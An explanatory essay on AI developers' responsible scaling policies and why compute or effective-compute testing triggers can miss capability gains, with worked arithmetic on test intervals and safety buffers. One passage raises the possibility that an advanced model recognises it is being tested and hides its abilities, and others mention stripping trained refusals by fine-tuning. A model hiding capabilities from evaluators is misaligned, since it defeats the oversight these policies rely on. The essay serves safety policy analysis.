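# Responsible scaling policies and risk-informed development policies: why capability can rise without scale increases

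## How scaling policies work and where compute enters them

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer commits to match its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities, and to hold back further training or release when the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. A month later OpenAI chose the name risk-informed development policy (RDP) for its own planned policy, reasoning that better algorithms can raise a model's abilities sharply without much more scale. It later called the document its Preparedness Framework. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the results.

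The idea came from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own account, and Anthropic (2023) credited the framework that ARC Evals and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were developing. ARC Evals hoped that both supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could accept the approach. If tests found dangerous abilities, development would halt until protections improved; otherwise it would continue. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes this approach conditional on sufficiently accurate tests, and the group conceded that the science was too new to guarantee them.

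The British government took up the idea almost at once. In September 2023, ahead of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the Technology Secretary asked companies to set out their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. "Responsible capability scaling" was the first of the nine areas of interest. Adding "capability" to the name was apt, because the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) called capabilities "the key driver of risk" and suggested a new risk assessment whenever fine-tuning or access to tools might make a model more dangerous. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this type, and four more joined them later. As of December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve such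 policies.

### From a dangerous ability to a pause

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that scaling policies have an "if-then structure". If a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. Such a policy needs a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, and a pause or delay if the safeguard is missing.

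Biological weapons are a simple example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon without AI. The worry is that a model could make that expertise widely available, for instance by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A capability threshold defines this worry as a specific level of ability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

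The developer then has to find out whether its model has reached that level. METR notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. A careless test will miss some of what a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may seem incapable when it is only refusing, so testers try to remove the refusals. They also supply good prompts and tools. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.

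ARC Evals proposed two safeguards for a model that crosses the threshold. Users, including the company's own staff, must be unable to get help with weapons from the model, and security must be strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief could undo the first safeguard by fine-tuning the model, which Anthropic judged could almost certainly remove trained refusals for less than 1% of the total training cost. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not release or use the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with the same ability until its security has improved. If it can prevent both, it can keep offering the model, which is likely to be good at medical research too.

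Anthropic based its version on AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is an example of ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. It set the warning tests to trigger somewhat below the danger threshold, as a safety buffer. If a model triggered a test, training could continue under ASL-3 security if that was ready. If it wasn't, training would stop while staff worked out how close the model was to the threshold. If the test had proved too sensitive, they would write a better one. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the safeguards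 were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic committed to locking down the weights immediately and having its leadership consider deleting them.

The "then" half of these if-then commitments has since weakened. Anthropic still states its thresholds as capabilities, but it now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. ARC Evals anticipated this problem in 2023. Its proposal allowed a developer to continue in that situation if it openly told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

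Holding a model back until safeguards catch up has also happened in practice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### Where a model's abilities come from

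None of this has involved counting computation yet. To see why anyone would, it helps to know how a model comes by its abilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. So a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, but can test the model's abilities, in biology for example, only once there is a model to test.

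Pretraining is the first and usually the broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. For example, a language model might process the start of a sentence from a chemistry textbook and predict the next word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to improve the prediction, and the process repeats over trillions of words. The model learns both grammar and chemistry this way.

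Post-training is everything the developer does afterward to improve the model. Fine-tuning on good answers can turn a model that only continues text into one that responds to questions. Reinforcement learning can reward it for writing code that runs correctly. Anthropic's 2023 policy also included prompt engineering, tools, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it work through a long task in steps. These three don't change the model's parameters, but they can still affect what it can do. With a web browser, for example, it can look up a procedure that was never in its training data.

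Inference compute is the computation used when someone runs the finished model. A user might have the model write a hundred versions of a program and keep the one that passes every check. This uses roughly a hundred times as much inference compute as a single attempt and adds nothing to the training compute. In guidelines for testers, METR (2024) listed heavier use of inference compute, which can lead to better actions, among the features it expected developers' own agents to have.

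Algorithmic progress covers improvements in method or data that give the same performance for less compute, or more performance for the same compute. If a cleaner dataset lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a model's performance. In an example from Anthropic, three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

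A raw FLOP count reflects only some of what makes a model capable. It rises with a longer training run, but not when the data improves, the model gains a browser, or users let it attempt a task a hundred times.

### Three jobs for compute

Whether that is a serious defect depends on how a rule uses the number. Rules might use it in three quite different ways, and people who argue about "compute thresholds" often have different uses in mind.

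Compute can serve as a scope threshold that determines which models or companies a rule covers. Laws that apply only above a fixed number of FLOP use compute this way. A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but its developer has duties that others do not. The serious failure is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because the rule then does not cover it.

Growth in compute can also serve as a testing trigger, the event or date that obliges a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but other triggers are possible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, mentions time, training compute, development stages, user access and inference compute as possible bases for lighter tests. With a poor trigger, the developer discovers dangerous capabilities late, perhaps after release, although the definition of a dangerous capability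 stays the same.

Finally, a policy can use compute as its measure of danger. A developer would then have to tighten security for a large model, whatever the biology tests had found, and could relax it for a small one. This would lead to heavy precautions around harmless models and too few around an efficient but dangerous one. Company policies have mostly avoided this approach. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and the EU code likewise requires companies to define risk tiers by capability, though they may add other measures.

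Compute can be both a trigger for testing and a stand-in for capability. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Naver says performance usually rises with size, so the amount of computing can serve as an indicator of capability. Compute can therefore prompt an early test, but the assessment still determines what safeguards the system needs.

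Anthropic's 2023 policy defined danger by capability and used compute mainly to decide when to test. Its description of an ASL-3 model contains no FLOP figure. The closest it comes is a margin for later improvement, under which a model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous abilities or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic was to test models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that reached ASL-3 through a new method, with no increase in compute, would still have needed ASL-3 safeguards, but the tests might not have detected the change in time.

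Both founding documents define "scaling" as more than an increase in size. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it meant increasing the capabilities of AI systems, whether through more training compute or through algorithmic improvements. A METR footnote extended "responsible scaling" to better plugins and tools, prompting, elicitation, and fine-tuning methods and datasets. Readers understandably came away with a narrower impression, since AI researchers often use "scaling" to mean larger models, more data and more compute, and Amodei told the summit that Anthropic tested at regular intervals "along the compute scaling curve".

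The disagreement between responsible scaling policies and risk-informed development policies is narrower and more practical than their names suggest. It is about what should trigger safety work. Serious tests for dangerous capabilities take a lot of time and often need their own fine-tuning, so a developer cannot run all of them every day on every version of a model and has to decide when to run them. Growth in training compute is an obvious trigger because the developer plans it in advance and can measure it as it happens. But a better dataset, a new tool or more time to reason can make a model more capable without any increase in training compute, so a trigger based on training compute alone can miss these gains.

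## The case for testing at fixed multiples of effective compute

Anthropic tried to close part of this gap by counting better algorithms as extra computation. From September 2023 until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around published risk reports, Anthropic was committed to testing for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold.

Testing at intervals is useful because nobody knows when a particular skill will appear. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that rapid general improvement was predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. A carmaker in that industry could not list the dangers in advance, but it could inspect each car before it had changed much from the last one. To do the same, an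 AI developer needs a way to measure how much its model has changed.

The measure that triggers testing has to be inexpensive to calculate because the tests themselves take considerable money and labor. For its first autonomy tests, Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each task and about $1,000 of computation per attempt, roughly the cost of a day of an expert's work. Someone then had to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed. Trials that compare people using a model with people using a search engine take even longer. In reflections published before the Seoul summit, Anthropic wrote that such trials need good expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics.

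Training compute is easy to track and lets a developer schedule its tests. A company that plans to use twenty times as much compute as it used for its last tested model, with the same methods, knows before it starts that the run will pass 4x and 16x, so it can book staff and outside experts for those points. If the run takes ten weeks, a test every three months might miss it entirely.

Compute also has an unusually orderly relationship with one measure of performance. When a language model predicts text that it has not seen before, its cross-entropy loss measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, over many factors of ten. A common form of this scaling law is

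L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of trained models. If α is 0.05, every fourfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 7%. This is true whether the increase is from 10²² to 4 × 10²² FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵, which is why it makes sense to space tests by multiples. A test every 10²⁴ FLOP would mean constant testing for the largest models and none at all for small ones.

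### Counting better methods as compute

Two models with the same FLOP count are comparable only if they were trained in the same way. To compare models trained in different ways, we can use effective compute, the number of operations a baseline training method would need to reach the same loss. If L₀(C) is the loss that the baseline reaches with C operations, a model with loss L has effective compute C*, where L₀(C*) = L. This value is unique because L₀ falls steadily as C increases.

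Suppose the baseline method reaches a loss of 1.90 with 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.80 with 4 × 10²⁵. A developer then uses a better method to train a new model to a loss of 1.80 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the better method is twice as efficient as the baseline. In general, if a run uses c times the baseline's FLOP and its method is a times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of c × a.

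Here both c and a are 2, so effective compute has risen fourfold and the developer has to test. Under a fourfold rule based on raw FLOP, the developer would have recorded only a doubling and continued without testing. By the time raw FLOP had risen fourfold, effective compute would have risen eightfold.

How often this matters depends on how fast methods improve. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic assumed that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 and that algorithmic efficiency had improved 2.8-fold a year. At those rates, raw compute takes almost twelve months to quadruple, while effective compute takes less than seven.

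The difficulty is measuring a. A developer knows c before the run starts, but can only estimate a from smaller experiments and then check the estimate as training proceeds. In 2023, Anthropic roughly defined effective compute as the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company planned to estimate this by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example using loss on a test set.

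This was convenient because developers already track loss throughout training. But loss is an average over everything in the test set. If a developer adds a lot of chemistry to the training data and removes some sports reporting, the model may become much better at chemistry while its average loss hardly changes.

Version 2.2 tied the definition of effective compute more closely to the abilities that worried Anthropic. A K-fold increase now meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would if its training compute grew by a factor of K. Anthropic planned to track this improvement during pretraining, using a weighted collection of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science.

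That would probably catch the chemistry model, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide whether a test happens. A model might improve by the equivalent of 8x in coding and 2x in science. If both subjects count equally, their geometric mean is 4x and testing begins. If science counts three times as much as coding, the weighted mean is about 2.8x and testing doesn't begin. Anthropic called the measurement "an open research question" and kept the option of replacing effective compute with a similar metric.

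Despite these doubts, Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If one of its models needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another model to the same level. It planned to compare the two models during the new one's pretraining, and to pause the run if its effective compute reached that of the existing model.

### A fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

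Regular tests can limit overshoot, which is how far a model gets past a capability level before anyone notices. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team explained that staff often called the warning level a "yellow line" and the dangerous level a "red line". Once a model passed the yellow line, the company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and a model past the red line would definitely have it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute between the two lines.

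In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level when it is tested. If the warning level is 1, the dangerous level is 6. A model at 0.99 does not trip the test, so training continues until the next one, when effective compute has risen fourfold to just under 4. The model trips this test, and effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 6/4, or 1.5, to reach the dangerous level. In general, a buffer of b and an interval of m leave a margin of b/m, so there is a margin only if the buffer is larger than the interval. The margin in this example is thin, because on a logarithmic scale the model has used up more than three quarters of the buffer before the second test.

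By the same arithmetic, a raw FLOP trigger could fail badly. If methods became twice as efficient between tests, a test at four times the raw compute would come at eight times the effective compute, well past the danger point. An efficiency gain of 1.5x would use up the whole margin.

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. The time this leaves for testing depends on the speed of the run. Suppose the last tested model used 10²⁵ FLOP and was just under the warning level, and a new run with the same method adds 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The new model is due for testing on day 40 and would reach the dangerous level on day 60, which leaves twenty days. If the new method is twice as efficient, the model is due for testing on day 20 and would reach the dangerous level on day 30, which leaves ten days. In version 2.2, Anthropic hoped to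 finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, so in either example it would have had to slow down or stop training to be sure of staying below the dangerous level.

If everything had gone to plan and Anthropic had to pause because safeguards were missing, its model would have only just crossed the test's threshold and would still be slightly below the dangerous level. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait.

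Anthropic also planned to act if testers had failed to draw out the full abilities of a model already released and the model could pass the tests. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, the company expected that it would rarely have to withdraw such a model altogether.

Testing a model partway through training is harder than testing a finished one, because the model has not gone through all of its fine-tuning and its performance may not follow compute in the usual way. Anthropic planned to fine-tune such models for the tests and to rely on the buffer for whatever it missed. It also thought that more dangerous levels might justify testing at every doubling of effective compute. This would double the number of tests and, with a sixfold buffer, raise the worst-case margin from 1.5x to 3x.

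### Why the rule also needed a calendar

So far the calculation covers only pretraining. New tools and better software around a finished model change neither its training compute nor its loss on a fixed test set. Anthropic's 2023 definition nominally covered improvements in fine-tuning, but test loss is a poor measure of them. The version 2.2 definition referred only to pretrained models. Anthropic said it counted post-training improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate their effect more precisely.

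Because capability can rise without an increase in scale, Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing every three months as well as at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A reader of Anthropic's reflections asked whether the three-month rule also applied during training, so that a long run would need a test after three months even if compute had not yet risen fourfold. The 2023 wording suggests it did, since it applied both rules "during model training and fine-tuning".

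A three-month interval was a reasonable match for the 1.5x margin. In version 2.2, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute per year. If those improvements arrive evenly, three months of them are equivalent to about 1.3x. In the worst case above, a model that gained 4x from pretraining and 1.3x from post-training would be at about 5.3x when tested, still below 6x. Six months of post-training would add about 1.7x instead, bringing the total to 6.9x. Anthropic moved to a six-month interval in October 2024, in the same revision that dropped the sixfold buffer.

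### Google DeepMind's sixfold interval

Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule with different numbers. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced it on 17 May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. In the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

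Its definition of effective compute was close to Anthropic's, using scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into a single number. By its rough estimate, a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That is about what one would expect if a developer used the extra compute to increase parameters and data by the same factor, because the square root of six is about 2.45.

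Google wanted its tests to give warning before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of what it called a critical capability level. The interval between tests was also 6x, so the guaranteed margin is 6/6, or 1. A model just under the warning level at one test could reach the critical level by the time the next was due, before anyone could run it. A model that gained both sixfold compute and three months of fine-tuning between tests could already be past the critical level by then. Google could avoid this by setting its warnings earlier than the minimum, and it said it would design them to give an adequate buffer. But unlike Anthropic, it had not built room for testing time into its numbers.

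If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise warning tests. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the testing interval was an "aim" rather than a commitment. Anthropic had committed more firmly to its interval, although its buffer size was also only an aim.

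OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also provided for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, as well as after any major algorithmic breakthrough. By the middle of 2024, three leading developers had settled on intervals of 2x, 4x and 6x. Some of that spread may reflect different costs or tolerance for risk, but it also suggests that nobody could yet derive the right interval from evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities grow.

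### Whether dangerous abilities rise smoothly

All of this arithmetic assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. The buffer is measured in compute, so to say that a model is six times below the dangerous level, a developer needs a curve that relates compute to what the model can do. Researchers have a good curve for loss, but not for how much a model would help a novice produce a pathogen.

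An ability can improve suddenly even while loss falls smoothly. If a task has ten steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about 3% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. If that progress happens within one fourfold interval, a model could go from nearly useless to quite useful at the task between two tests.

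Good test design can deal with some of this. Anthropic's autonomy tests used simpler precursors of the behavior it feared, such as building a basic worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so the tests could detect an ability while it was still unreliable. In the ten-step example, the model that completes the task only 3% of the time would have about a one in four chance of passing, and the one that succeeds 11% of the time would have about a two in three chance.

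But this works only if the testers have chosen the right precursors. A model might find a route to a dangerous result that none of the tests cover. Anthropic also raised the possibility that a much more advanced model could realize it was being tested and hide what it could do. More compute could then make the model more dangerous without improving its test scores.

Anthropic's own account of its models gave some support to this objection. In 2024, while defending regular testing, Anthropic wrote that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate. It added that the scaling laws behind dangerous capabilities would "ideally" be smooth, and that it hoped one day to predict precisely how much more capable the next generation would be in a given domain.

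If a model went straight past the dangerous level, Anthropic planned to revise its policy afterward, for instance by testing more often. But more frequent tests are a good remedy only if the ability grew smoothly and the interval between tests was too long. If the ability appeared in a jump, halving the interval would give the developer no particular reason to expect a warning next time.

Even with a smooth curve, the size of the buffer is hard to establish. The direct method would be to train a series of models and find the effective compute at which one trips the warning test and at which one becomes dangerous, but this requires building the dangerous model. Otherwise, a developer has to extrapolate from weaker models or harmless tasks. Anthropic set its autonomy warning at half of the tasks, and described this as a conservative figure that would provide the buffer. Half is a sensible threshold,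 but a pass rate doesn't measure compute, so only measurements across models of different sizes could show that passing half the tasks leaves a sixfold gap in effective compute before models become dangerous.

In its October 2024 review, after a year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it expected that it might later need quantitative predictions. Its view of the risk may well have been right for the models of 2024, but Anthropic was relying on smooth progress to excuse the lack of a buffer that was meant partly to protect against surprises.

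The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered, or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but the member of its stress-testing team, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said the tests had significantly underestimated the models, which were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That distance would be much less reassuring for a model near the warning level, where an elicitation error worth 1.5x in effective compute would use up the worst-case margin.

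Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer without setting a new figure because it concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. It instead required testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to forecast informally how further training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round. The fourfold interval stayed, but without a buffer of known size it no longer guaranteed any particular margin.

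*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found six-month intervals between tests acceptable for the time being, but argued that once models were closer to being dangerous, a recent test and a buffer would not be enough and the developer should test the final model before release. It acknowledged that this could delay releases and encourage companies to rush their tests. Version 2.2 of the RSP had a more limited provision. If a model was barely below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

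## OpenAI's case that capability can rise without scale

OpenAI objected to the word "scaling" before it had written its own policy. In October 2023, it announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, and asked the team to develop a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The policy would describe how the company tested for dangerous capabilities, what protective actions it could take, and who would oversee its decisions during development.

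In a separate document for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI explained that it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because it could experience "dramatic increases in capability without significant increase in scale", for example through better algorithms. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, quotes the original wording in a footnote to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which he wrote just before the summit.

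Within two months OpenAI had dropped the policy's new name too. It edited the summit document to give the same reason for calling the policy a Preparedness Framework. In the edited text, OpenAI (2023) also wrote that the framework applies whether new capabilities come from "scale, algorithmic improvements, or other optimizations". Soares quoted only the sentence about the name, so this one may have been in the original. It is the more useful of the two because it is about what the policy covers. "Other optimizations" is broad enough to include fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning.

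OpenAI gave no measurement or example of a dramatic increase in capability, but it had some experience classifying models by capability. It ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, and the board had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model to cross that threshold. The board dealt only with release, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain scale or capability.

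### The argument step by step

OpenAI's sentence is short, but it contains an argument that we can write out in full:

1. How dangerous a model could be depends on what it can do.
2. What it can do depends on methods and data as well as on scale.
3. Methods and data can improve while scale stays the same.
4. So a trigger that tracks only scale may not go off while a model becomes more dangerous.

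A developer that decides when to test by scale alone can miss increases in capability. Suppose a model's capability is K = f(S, A), where S is scale, A is the quality of the methods and data, and K rises with both. The developer tests when S reaches m times its value at the last test. If A rises while S stays constant, K rises but the developer doesn't test, for any m greater than 1. Lowering the threshold from a fourfold increase to a doubling, or even to a 10% increase, would therefore not help.

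Safeguards affect how dangerous a model is. A model that could help build a weapon is less of a threat if nobody can get that help from it. To account for this, OpenAI rated each model twice under its later framework, once without safeguards and once with them. The first premise concerns only the rating without safeguards, which developers use to decide what protection a model needs. Anthropic and METR accepted this use of the rating when they defined their thresholds by capability.

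Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Almost everyone accepts that methods sometimes improve while scale stays the same. A much stronger claim is that they can improve enough to take a model past a dangerous level before the next test. OpenAI's word "dramatic" suggests the stronger claim, which needs evidence about how fast methods improve capability.

Anthropic estimated yearly gains from better pretraining methods and from post-training. If those gains multiply, they would use up its sixfold buffer in roughly ten months, even with no increase in raw training compute.

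In practice, developers have also been increasing scale, so a trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw compute would go off after almost a year. With all three sources of growth, however, a model that started just below the warning level would use up its buffer in about six months. By the time the trigger went off, the total improvement would be equivalent to roughly thirty times the original compute. These are informal estimates from one company, and the gains may not combine this simply. Still, they suggest that a raw compute trigger is more likely to go off too late than not at all.

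### Which triggers fail

A trigger based only on raw FLOP therefore fails for the reason OpenAI gave. Raw compute may still be useful for other purposes. Soares, who quoted OpenAI's sentence with apparent approval, also recommended that governments set compute thresholds for AI companies, and capability thresholds more generally.

OpenAI's argument is much weaker against an effective-compute trigger, which already counts more efficient pretraining. For the argument to apply, its third premise would have to be that capability can improve while *effective compute* stays the same. That is true only of gains that the measure doesn't count.

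Anthropic's actual policy is even harder to fault on these grounds, because its three-month rule did not depend on compute. The table below shows how each rule would respond to four kinds of improvement, starting from a model the developer has just tested.

| Improvement since the last test | Test at 4x raw compute | Test at 4x effective compute | Anthropic's 2023 rule: 4x effective compute or three months |
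|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the compute, same methods | Test | Test | Test |
| Same compute, pretraining four times as efficient | No test | Test | Test |
| More chemistry data, average loss almost unchanged | No test | No test if the measure is average loss | Test within three months |
| New tools for a finished model | No test | No test | Test within three months |

Part of OpenAI's objection still applies to Anthropic's combined rule. A developer might find a much better fine-tuning method the day after it finishes its tests. If the method's effect doesn't show up in effective compute, the next test could be almost three months away, or six under Anthropic's later interval. Whether this matters depends on how much a model can improve in that time. This is a reasonable criticism of the interval, but a much weaker claim than the suggestion that a responsible scaling policy overlooks algorithmic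 progress.

### What was left to disagree about

Five weeks before OpenAI objected to the name "responsible scaling policy", a footnote in Anthropic's September 2023 policy had defined scaling to include any dramatic increase in capability, whatever its cause. OpenAI was using the word in its more familiar sense, so the disagreement was about terminology. Both companies agreed that a safety policy should cover capability gains from better algorithms.

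OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the UK government's term, "responsible capability scaling", which already names capability as the thing that grows. But OpenAI had a fair point about communication. Few people read footnotes, and even those who do may forget an unusual definition. An engineer who finds a better way to filter training data might not realize that a "scaling" policy applies to her work, and would be more likely to see that a "development" policy does. Changing the name wouldn't by itself make anyone run a test, however, and a company could solve the communication problem by telling its engineers what the policy covers.

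Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had a different complaint about the name. He thought it suggested that the speed of scaling mattered most. Anthropic's footnote doesn't help much with this, because a broader definition of scaling can still leave the impression that AI is safe if companies scale it at the right speed. Someone who thinks the main question is whether developers understand their systems well enough to control them would see little difference between limiting how fast compute grows and limiting how fast capability grows.

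Soares objected to the word "responsible" in the name. In MIRI's commentary he wrote that there was "no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He quoted OpenAI's sentence in a footnote to this claim. It supported his position, since he wanted to stop progress from better algorithms as well as from larger models. He still thought it was good for companies to start writing down the conditions under which they would pause.

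The point about algorithms had little effect on how these critics ranked the two companies. Soares ranked Anthropic's policy slightly above OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of more dangerous future models more seriously. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, ranked them about equal. He thought a proper comparison would depend on the contents of OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI had not yet published.

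OpenAI didn't treat responsible scaling policies as a rival idea either. When it published its framework that December, it credited other organizations for publishing such policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Its policy on when to test has changed considerably since then.

### The doubling rule of December 2023

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test continually, as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". It would test before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI therefore adopted a compute trigger with a shorter interval than Anthropic's two months after objecting to the word "scaling". This makes sense if OpenAI was objecting to relying on scale alone.

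The breakthrough clause would be unnecessary if effective compute captured every algorithmic gain. OpenAI may have thought that the measure would miss some gains, or that a large discovery should prompt a test before anyone had worked out how much compute it was worth. The effective-compute condition covers smaller gains that compound. Ten pretraining improvements of 8% each would more than double effective compute, though none would be a breakthrough by itself.

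Small improvements to tools or fine-tuning could meet neither of these conditions. Only the general promise to catch any non-trivial change would cover them, and that promise is difficult to apply because the company needs some sign that capability has changed before it knows a test is due, but the test is the best way to find out. A rule based on an exact multiple of compute covers fewer cases, but it is much easier to check whether a company has followed it.

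OpenAI also tried to draw out more of each model's ability than a simple test would show. It planned to use tailored prompts and versions of the model without safeguards, fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. This matters for the argument about algorithms because an attacker could use the same techniques without training a larger model.

The framework defined its risk levels by what a model could do in areas such as cybersecurity, and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. One of the framework's examples of a "critical" ability was independently finding and validating a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. OpenAI evidently considered an improvement of that size important, whether a person or a model found it. Under the doubling rule, OpenAI would have had to run new tests as soon as it used a slightly larger improvement in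 training, even with no increase in FLOP.

OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a fixed safety buffer. If it expected a model to reach "high" risk before safeguards were applied, it would strengthen its security by the time the model got there. The Preparedness team would also report monthly to the company's leaders and board. Unlike a buffer measured in compute, a forecast can account for a new method the company already plans to use. But its accuracy depends on the forecasters' skill, and OpenAI described its own risk levels as speculative.

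### Dropping the multiple in 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had more direct experience of the problem it had described, having released reasoning models such as o1, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI could therefore develop and release better models more often, and it needed tests that could keep up.

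This gives the 2023 argument some support from a company that was in a position to know, though OpenAI published no figures with it. It also requires a slightly different reading of "without scale", because reasoning models still need training and use extra inference compute each time they think at length. Someone who counts all of this computation could reasonably say that scale had increased, but outside pretraining. A company whose trigger depends mainly on pretraining still has the same practical problem, because the model has improved more than the measure suggests.

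OpenAI responded by dividing its tests into two groups. Automated tests, which it called scalable evaluations, would run on every covered model before deployment. A score above a level OpenAI had chosen in advance would indicate that the model might have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, could then ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts. The original case for using compute as a trigger depended partly on the cost of testing, so cheap tests weaken it.

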